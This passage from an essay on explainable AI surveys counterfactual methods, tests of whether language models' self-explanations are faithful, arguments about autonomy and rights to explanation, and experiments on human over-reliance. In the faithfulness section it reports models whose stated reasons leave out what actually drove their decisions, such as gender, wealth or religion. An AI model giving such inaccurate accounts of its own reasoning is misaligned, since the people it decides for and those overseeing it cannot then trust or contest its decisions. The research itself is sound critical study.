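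LIME-LLM needs only 20 altered texts per explanation, which limits queries to the classifier. Working with whole sentences also reduces queries, since a ten-sentence letter has only 1,024 combinations of sentences to keep or drop. Rezaee and colleagues go further by training a surrogate on prompts and responses collected in advance. A smaller network then learns from the surrogate to pick out the sentences in a prompt that most influenced part of a response, with no further queries. They describe the result as observational rather than causal, so the network may pick out a sentence that tends to accompany an answer without affecting it.

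### Counterfactual texts from a second model

A rewritten text that reverses the decision can serve as a counterfactual explanation. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, which prompts a language model for a small edit that should change a classifier's answer, then runs the classifier on the result. If the answer stays the same, the language model gets feedback and tries again, until the answer changes or a set number of rounds is reached. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words from a method such as SHAP, or the language model's own written criticism of its attempt.

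The table shows how often the smallest of three language models reversed the answer of BERT, the neural network used as the classifier. FIZLE is an earlier method that makes a single attempt. In the inference task, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | FIZLE, one attempt | iFlip without feedback | iFlip with written criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 58.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
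| News topics | 30.8% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Inference, first sentence edited | 30.5% | 50.8% | 63.8% |
| Inference, second sentence edited | 40.4% | 77.8% | 77.0% |

Most of the gain seems to come from checking the answer and trying again. Written criticism made a large difference in only one row of the table, and for news topics, feedback that named random words did better than either version shown there, at 79.4 percent. Averaged over all models and tasks, iFlip reversed the answer 78.8 percent more often than three earlier methods, but its texts were about 5 percent less similar to the originals. Three people who rated counterfactuals for ten news articles also preferred iFlip, though the study is too small to support a firm conclusion.

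The same loop could work on a language model that can be reached only through an interface, because the check uses only the final answer. However, Wang and colleagues tested it on BERT and a similar classifier. If a model's answers vary from run to run, stopping at the first success is risky. When five useless edits each have a 20 percent chance of getting a "yes", at least one will appear to work about two times in three. The explainer would have to run each successful text several more times before giving it to an applicant.

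### Testing the model's own reasons

Anyone can also ask a language model to explain its own decision. This takes one request, and the reply reads like a reason, but it may not reflect what influenced the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does. To test faithfulness, they change one feature of the case, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention that feature.

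In an early study of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) took ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence that made one or the other a slightly more plausible answer, according to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025). Turpin and colleagues found that models sometimes chose according to a stereotype and justified the choice with the evidence.

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. They repeated the question 100 times, and it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

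To measure the effect of an edit, they compare the shares of each answer y before the edit, P(y), and after it, P′(y):

effect = Σ P′(y) · ln( P′(y) / P(y) )

An effect of zero means the edit changed nothing. In the nursing example, the raw percentages give an effect of 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effect of each idea in a question and how often the explanations cite that idea.

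One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined". Its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help. GPT-4o had explained its "undetermined" answers by citing the question's ambiguity, but the mention of wealth was also a cause. Over 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with margins of error too wide to rank them.

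Such tests usually depend on someone guessing which features matter. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose the features, edit the applications and check the reasoning. One reversed decision proves little when answers vary. Random reversals should go in both directions about equally often, so the method tests whether reversals in one direction outnumber those in the other. It flags a feature if they do and the reasoning cites that feature in no more than 30 percent of the reversed cases.

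In a test with 2,500 loan applications, a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. In hiring, the flagged effects of gender and race all favoured women and Black applicants, by 2.7 to 5.1 points. But across all the tasks, about a third of the flagged effects had a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero, so some may be very small.

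Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men in a different task, estimating salaries. Every model gave higher estimates for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, but these versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" instead of "empathetic". With identical adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter. These details rarely had a measurable effect on how warm or assertive the candidates seemed in the written recommendations, so an employer who checked only for such differences in wording could miss the difference in estimated salary.

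Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés with and without a request for a rationale, and report in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that the request may amplify bias. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that such requests can also make predictions worse, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. An auditor who asks for reasons when the employer does not may therefore see different decisions from those the employer sees.

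### What would have changed the model's mind?

A model can explain its own decision with a counterfactual, which is easier to check than a general reason. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on small tables about income, house prices and heart disease. Each table contained every combination of values for two to four features. They asked each model to classify every case, which revealed exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its answer would change, and gave it the altered case in a new conversation.

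When the researchers asked the models only for a counterfactual, the proposed edits usually reversed the answer but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but in 46 percent of cases where it had classified a house as cheap, it proposed the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the edits were often too small to reverse the answer. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all three tables, the models found a smallest working change only 15 percent of the time. For the refused applicant, the first kind of answer would be like recommending an income of 200,000, which would reverse the decision but is too high to be useful advice, and the second would be like recommending 31,000, which would not be enough.

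Random variation does not explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, with the randomness turned up, and its classifications varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. Ninety-one percent of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings. The researchers found no attempt by another model to predict its own answer in 30 of its reasoning traces. Telling that model to make this prediction raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent.

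*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that model size makes a large difference. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model reversed its own answer 4 percent of the time and the largest 89 percent. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with ability, but the models they tested were all fairly large. Reviews are also easier to work with than numerical data, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" may be enough to reverse the answer, whereas a number has to cross a threshold that the model may not be able to predict.

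Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to list the decisive words before editing them. The edits then usually overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, but they were not reliably better explanations, since success rates rose in 11 of 20 settings and fell in 9.

### Predicting the next decision

An incomplete reason can still be useful if it helps people anticipate what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 newer models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from tables about health, income and business. Other language models saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

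gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25 percent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 percent. The researchers prefer this measure to tests with hidden cues, because the cues mislead newer models less often, which makes those tests less informative.

Much of this gain does not depend on self-knowledge. When the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family, and by even less for the other families. A plausible account of the case from any capable model therefore provides most of the benefit, although the model's own account was consistently a little better.

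Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models wrongly predicted the answer to the second case after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. It swerved when the genders were reversed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations also helped human participants, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers built the second case. An applicant can use a stated reason as a guess about what to change, but should test it before relying on it.

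### Putting LIME and SHAP into words

A language model can also describe an explanation that another method has calculated. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) applies LIME and SHAP to neural networks that detect faults in power systems and predict buildings' energy use. A language model receives the prediction, the main features and the direction of their influence, and writes five points for readers without technical training. The language model is describing another model's decision, and any errors in its description add to those from LIME or SHAP.

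The refused applicant's SHAP values were −0.5 for income, −0.5 for debt and 0 for the guarantor, compared with a person who had an income of 40 and a debt of 5. A language model might write, "Your income was too low and your debt too high, so improving both would help." This leaves out the person used for comparison, so the applicant wouldn't know what "too low" refers to. It also adds advice that the SHAP values don't support, and wrongly suggests that both income and debt have to change. It doesn't mention the guarantor, because that value was zero.

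One of Nanduri and colleagues' five points covers possible biases or limitations. A list of feature weights contains little information about either, so the language model probably has to draw on general knowledge to write this point. Nanduri and colleagues' near-perfect scores for fidelity and stability apply to LIME and SHAP, not to the language model's prose, but a reader could mistake them for evidence that the prose is accurate.

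This prose is easier to check than a model's account of its own decision, because the numbers behind it are available. A bank can compare each sentence with the SHAP values and delete any claim they don't support. It can also print the values and the comparison person beside the text, or use a fixed template, which reads less smoothly but prevents invented reasons.

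## The argument that explanation protects human autonomy

The Pisa group claimed that accurate, readable explanations preserve human autonomy, people's capacity to decide and act for reasons of their own, but offered little argument for the claim. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an explanation of each recommendation its system makes, and gives every refused applicant an explanation of the refusal. Their needs differ because the officer has to make a judgement and the applicant has to live with the result, so the claim needs a separate argument for each.

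### One argument for each person

For the decision-maker, the argument has five premises:

1. A decision is a person's own only if they can accept, reject or overrule the system's output for reasons they can assess. (Conceptual)
2. The output alone does not give them such reasons. (Empirical)
3. An explanation shows them what the output really rests on, in terms they can assess. (Empirical)
4. People who receive explanations use them to tell good outputs from bad ones. (Empirical)
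5. Having a person make this decision is worth what it costs. (Moral, but the cost is empirical)

For the affected person, the premises are different:

1. People have a strong interest in planning around the decisions that shape their lives, contesting them and holding someone to account. (Moral)
2. They cannot do this without knowing the reasons for the decisions. (Empirical)
3. An explanation gives them those reasons in a form they can use. (Empirical)
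4. They have the means to act on it, such as time, money or an appeal that someone will hear. (Empirical)
5. Providing explanations does not cost others too much. (Moral, but the cost is empirical)

A bank could satisfy one argument and ignore the other. It could show its officers the full reasons and tell applicants nothing, or it could publish its rules and let a computer apply them without any officer.

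Sometimes neither the person making a decision nor the person affected by it is given the reasons. In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted him to move into her apartment, and the manager screened him with CrimSAFE, a program that checks tenants' criminal records. It reported a disqualifying record but not the date, nature or outcome of any charge. He had no criminal convictions, but the manager turned him down. The manager could not judge whether the record mattered for someone in Mikhail's condition, and Carmen had no specific charge to dispute.

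### Control over the decision

Luciano Floridi and colleagues gave an influential version of the decision-maker's argument in 2018. In their view, AI will promote human autonomy only if our "decision about who should decide" rests on "knowledge of how AI would act instead of us" (quoted in Robbins 2019, *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*). They call the property that makes this knowledge possible explicability.

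Read closely, this claim is about the choice to delegate. A hospital considering a program to read scans needs to know how the program behaves, and it could learn much of this by testing the program on old scans. This does not mean that a doctor needs an explanation of each new result. Robbins finds that most principles of this kind rest on a more demanding idea, that an explanation gives a person meaningful human control by letting them accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a particular decision.

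The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons, and note that it still has no generally accepted definition. Their own definition requires that people understand how a system makes decisions and can intervene effectively when it goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two other conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for the outcome can be traced to a human being.

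A lender could meet both of these conditions without explaining any single refusal. Its system might reliably ignore race, as its managers intend, and the lender might name a manager who answers for the system's mistakes. Explanation is therefore only one possible means to control under this definition, whereas Liu and Xu's definition requires it.

Control also depends on whether the person can still do the job. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, object that accounts of meaningful control assume this ability is always there. They cite a study in which doctors found fewer growths during unassisted colonoscopies after several months of routine AI assistance. Margondai and colleagues call the evidence for such effects "convergent rather than conclusive", since several of the studies are only correlational. If the effect is real,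 a doctor may understand why the system reached a diagnosis but no longer have the skill to see that it is wrong.

### Speaking up for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) makes the most detailed case for the affected person. The paper begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. Because he does not know the rules, he cannot obey them or show that anyone has misapplied them. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to put one's interests to those who make the rules (representation), to plan one's conduct around the rules (agency), and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected (accountability).

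The argument applies to institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which some people have authority over others. Vredenburgh holds that these institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves. A right to explanation also requires that explanations protect this interest in self-advocacy better than the alternatives do, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens they impose.

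Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to consider whether something less than an explanation would be enough. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have complained. To see that a test is a poor ground for rejection, they need to know why the employer thinks it is relevant.

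Vredenburgh therefore wants two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it. The invented lender might explain that it requires income to exceed debt by 25 because borrowers with less to spare have often defaulted. A causal explanation describes what generally produces the outcome the rule is meant to reward, such as the habits that help people repay their loans. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals provide neither. The refused applicant learns from a counterfactual that a debt of 5 would have been low enough, but not why the lender cares about debt or whether its threshold is reasonable. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the classifier and still leave out what a person needs to contest the rule.

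Knowing a system's general rules can be enough to correct mistakes in individual cases. Vredenburgh describes an Australian program that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the program would assume an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person had no work and was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without seeing the calculation behind them.

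In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that recourse is valuable because it is robust, meaning that a person could reverse unfavourable decisions in a wide range of circumstances, not just one. They hold that this security supports trust and the ability to pursue plans over time. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Alfano adds that this security matters most for marginalised people, whose situation is already precarious, and gives the victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example.

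Robbins doubts that explanations give applicants much control. An applicant who learns that the bank objected to their debt-to-income ratio cannot tell whether the ratio was high enough to justify a refusal, so Robbins would give the explanation to the person who uses the system instead. Vredenburgh would address the problem by giving people free access to experts. Before Indiana automated its welfare system, a caseworker could tell people which form or signature was missing. Afterward, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant would.

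Vredenburgh considers explanations of complex algorithms cheap to produce, because engineers can train a simpler model that imitates the original. But the simpler model may mislead the people it is meant to help, as LORE's counterfactual rules often did in their original tests. A bank with an opaque model would therefore have to pay to check its explanations, whereas a bank with a readable model could give its actual rule at little cost.

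Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases or for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. According to MINT Research, with which both are affiliated, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their position leaves room for duties in particular settings, so a welfare office could owe people reasons even if online shops do not.

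### If a decision needs reasons, why use a black box?

Robbins accepts that some decisions require explanations but denies that a system must be explainable just because it uses AI. A parent may demand to know why a daughter hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Similarly, a bank owes an applicant reasons for refusing a loan, but it need not explain why its software flagged a card payment as suspicious, since the customer can confirm the payment. Requiring every AI system to be explainable would rule out useful tools that do little harm.

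Robbins argues that when a decision does need reasons, an explanation helps a loan officer check it only if the officer already knows which considerations are acceptable. But a bank that knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that no opaque system should make a decision that requires an explanation.

Robbins's catch does not account for the difference between knowing which factors matter and knowing how much each one matters. A loan officer may be sure that income and debt are relevant and that height is not, without knowing how much extra income makes up for a given debt. Machine learning can estimate this from repayment records, and an explanation can still reveal that a system uses height. Robbins's choice between handwritten rules and opaque models also leaves out models that are learned from data but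 that people can read.

A bank also cannot always list the acceptable considerations in advance. It may see nothing wrong with using postcodes until an explanation shows that its system relies on a few where most residents belong to one ethnic group. Robbins allows for a similar discovery in medicine. If a diagnostic system turned out to rely on eye colour, researchers could test the link and, if it held, add eye colour to an ordinary program. Robbins treats this as a gain in knowledge, not as a way of controlling decisions. For the bank, however, the discovery about postcodes would be a reason to stop refusing people because of them.

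### When the system is right more often

The philosophers Alex London and Maya Krishnan argue that tested accuracy can justify relying on a system that nobody understands. Medicine has long worked this way; doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Robbins, too, would judge some systems by accuracy alone. One checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and is right 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human operators. Another classifies photographs of moles, and a false alarm leads at worst to an unnecessary biopsy. Dermatologists also find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like.

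A more recent study points to a larger downside of insisting on human judgement, at least in diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports the study, which appeared in *Science* that month. The company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. At these rates, physicians deciding 100 such cases without the system would get 47 more wrong than it would. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and physicians 47 percent.

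A hospital could instead let the system make a diagnosis and have a physician review it. Let r be the share of the system's wrong diagnoses that the physician corrects, and c the share of its right diagnoses that the physician replaces with wrong ones. On the very hard cases, the pair's accuracy is then

0.83 · (1 − c) + 0.17 · r

The physician's review improves on the system only if the share of errors corrected is almost five times the share of right diagnoses overruled. If the physician corrects 36 percent of the errors, accuracy rises by about 6 percentage points. Overruling 7.4 percent of the right diagnoses would cancel that gain, and overruling 10 percent would lower accuracy to about 81 percent. Explanations would be worth providing here if they helped physicians correct more errors without overruling more right diagnoses, which experiments would need to test.

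*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination did better when it was not. A human reviewer may therefore do the most harm when the system already outperforms the reviewer, which is when review is least needed.

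For diagnoses like those in Microsoft AI's study, this evidence counts heavily against the physician's claim to decide. Exercising one's own judgement has value, but letting physicians decide would lead to more missed diagnoses. The evidence counts less against the patient's own claims. A correct diagnosis of cancer does not settle whether someone should accept a harsh treatment in return for a few more months of life. To make that choice, the patient has to know what each treatment involves and how likely it is to work, and explaining the diagnostic system provides little of this information. A patient who knows the two success rates and asks for the system's diagnosis is also exercising autonomy.

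Accuracy is also a weaker defence of black boxes outside medicine. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't fully test those decisions. For a prison sentence, there may be no correct answer to test against. And an accurate result can rest on an unacceptable reason. Robbins imagines a program that flags a man as dangerous because of his race, and the man happens to be dangerous. This would count as a success in an accuracy check, but an explanation could reveal the fault. Some other faults are found by testing rather than by explanation. The mole classifier performs poorly on dark skin although it does not use skin colour as a reason, so finding the problem requires testing it on patients with different skin colours.

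Vredenburgh proposes a rule for systems that are accurate but hard to explain well. If the stakes are high and the system imposes harms or decides on entitlements, institutions should not use it unless people can learn how to comply with its rules. If it distributes benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use it. This would exclude an opaque system for cutting off welfare payments. It has less force against a diagnostic system, because patients are not being assessed on whether they followed rules.

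### Explanations that steer, or that change nothing

An explanation can influence people without giving them more control. If a lender tells an applicant only about the option it prefers, the applicant acts for a true reason, but the lender selected that reason for its own benefit. A bank can steer its loan officers in the same way by showing them only the reasons that support the system's recommendation.

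Applicants who know nothing about a decision depend on the lender even more, so withholding explanations would not make them freer. A better response is to have lenders publish the whole rule or let applicants test changes themselves, which would make it harder for lenders to steer them.

Even a complete and honest explanation may leave people with no more options than before. Learning what income would have been enough doesn't help an applicant without recourse get the loan. *From Explanation to Recommendation* proposes treating recourse as recommending actions rather than explaining decisions, and judging it by what people are actually able to do and be, which is the standard of the capability approach. By that standard, advice that nobody can follow is worth very little. Vredenburgh agrees that explanations depend on other protections. A person who learns why an office stopped their benefits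 can't overturn the decision if there is no appeal. When people have few ways to get something they badly need, creating more ways may help them more than better advice about the existing ones.

An explanation can have value even for someone who can't change the outcome. The applicant can stop wasting effort on this lender and try another. Carmen Arroyo had reason to want to know why the manager had rejected her son, even if it was too late to do anything about it, because otherwise she could not make sense of what had happened to her family. Other people may also be able to use an explanation. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know how those with governing power use it and to challenge them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. Voters could change a harsh rule that no single applicant can hope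 to meet.

### Oversight that leaves out the affected person

Many policies try to protect autonomy by placing a person between the system and the decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that researchers studying such oversight concentrate on the judge, physician or recruiter who operates the system. They examine whether the operator exercises sound judgement, but not whether the affected person can question and reshape the decision. An officer might understand every refusal while the applicants remain in Josef K.'s position.

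Ji also thinks that recourse starts too late, because it takes the person's goal as given. A student may choose to study computer science because AI has made the degree look valuable, although AI is also changing the junior jobs that the degree used to lead to. Ji calls this an illusion of opting, in which people seem to make a major life choice while losing the ability to form and revise their own aims. The objection matters little to an applicant who already wants a loan for good reasons, but it matters more to pupils whose school uses a system to suggest careers, since the suggestions may shape what they want. Ji supports the argument with examples and philosophical analysis, so how often this happens is still an open empirical question.

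An organization can also use a human overseer to deflect criticism. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for advertising a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe, without showing what that person does. They point out that "in the loop" blurs the difference between receiving information and having control. A loan officer who gets a copy of every refusal is informed, but may have no power to reverse any of them. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a related wrong, in which people insert technology into their decisions and so obscure their responsibility for the results. The two can occur together, as when managers blame the computer for a refusal and, if someone questions the computer, point to the officer who signed the refusal.

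Wilson and colleagues would judge whether an overseer has real control by looking at what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. They also suggest recording how often overseers overrule the system. A low rate alone is not enough to show that oversight is weak, since the system may be good, but the time available can be more revealing. An officer who signs 500 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Attaching an explanation to every file would make the refusals look more carefully considered, but the officer would hardly have time to read it.

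## What explanations do to human decision-makers in experiments

Even with plenty of time and an explanation, a loan officer can still sign a wrong refusal. The case for giving officers explanations depends on their using them to tell good outputs from bad ones. Researchers have tested whether people do this in experiments with thousands of participants. In a typical experiment, participants make a series of decisions with a system's advice, some with explanations and some without, and the researchers compare how often people follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

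### Counting good and bad reliance

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. An officer who accepts every output also gets 80 right, while one who overrules 15 of the 20 wrong outputs and 5 of the 80 right ones gets 75 + 15 = 90. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) measure over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, shown in the last column of the table.

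| How the officer uses the system | Right outputs kept (of 80) | Errors corrected (of 20) | Correct decisions | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| Overrules 20 cases at random | 64 | 4 | 68 | 80% |
| Overrules 5 right outputs and 15 errors | 75 | 15 | 90 | 25% |
| Overrules 10 errors and nothing else | 80 | 10 | 90 | 50% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show how people use explanations. The last two officers score the same, although one accepts twice as many of the system's errors as the other. If an explanation made an officer more willing to accept the system's outputs, right or wrong, the total could stay at 90 while over-reliance doubled.

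### Readable models and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Half saw the model's coefficients and half saw only its predictions. The two models made the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

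In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what price a model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. A comparison group had no model. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

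Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting a model's large mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this figure stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. For another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model gave the most accurate estimates.

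A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, so the researchers could measure how far the advice moved them:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the two-feature model with visible coefficients as for the opaque eight-feature model. People who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people had overlooked the odd combination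 of rooms because the extra detail overwhelmed them.

Larger models are also harder to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider readable, and to predict how those outputs would change if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. A bank that replaces an opaque model with a readable one may still find faults more easily before release, but it can't count on its officers to notice them in daily work.

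### More persuasion without better judgement

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the systems in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1 percent accuracy alone and 74.6 percent with the system's help, which was still below the 87.0 percent the system reached alone. In such a task, anything that persuades people to accept more of the system's advice will raise their accuracy, whether or not they get better at recognising its errors.

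Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and systems were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The systems were right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the exam questions. Everyone who had help saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME or by a researcher, and for the exam it was a short written argument. Participants earned a bonus if they beat the system on the reviews, which they couldn't do by always following its answers.

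On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the system 84 percent. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw LIME's highlights were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either, even when a person had prepared them.

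For beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but these opposite effects were hidden in the totals. For book reviews, however, the explanations helped when the system was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes there obvious.

Bansal and colleagues tried to limit this persuasion by giving arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve, because doubting an answer helps only if the person can work out the right one.

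Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which design worked. On beer reviews, 70 percent of participants found the system's help useful when it included explanations prepared by a person and adapted to the system's confidence, compared with 57 percent when it showed only its answer and confidence. On the exam, the figures were 63 and 45 percent. A bank that chose its software by surveying its officers might pay for explanations that did not affect their decisions.

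### The effort of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because they don't examine the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, in which a checklist or a pause makes a doctor think before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated system recognised the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals.

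Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table combines these last three designs and shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

| Group | Right, all meals | Right when the system was wrong | Accepted the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 42% | 49% | not applicable |
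| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but when the system was wrong, they still did much worse than people who worked without the system. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the system was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so forcing appears to have lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent on the meals where the system was right. People had also become more sceptical of good advice. Everyone who used the system received explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with the advice alone.

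People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its substitute, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the system was wrong, their success rate rose from 2 to 11 percent. The rise for everyone else, from 3 to 6 percent, was not statistically significant.

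Vasconcelos and colleagues treat accepting a system's advice as a choice that depends on the effort and reward of checking it. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents and the system is wrong one time in five. Checking every answer can add at most 2 cents per case on average. Someone who would need to earn 3 cents to make a check worth the effort will accept every answer unchecked. If an explanation makes checking easy enough that they would do it for 1 cent, checking becomes worthwhile.

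Five studies with 731 people in total tested this idea by asking them to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, which went through a wall when the system was wrong. In the first study, explanations had no clear effect on over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, they reduced over-reliance and accuracy rose.

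The later studies varied the effort of checking the explanation and the reward for correct answers. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted path rather than a written list of turns. It also fell when the researchers paid more.

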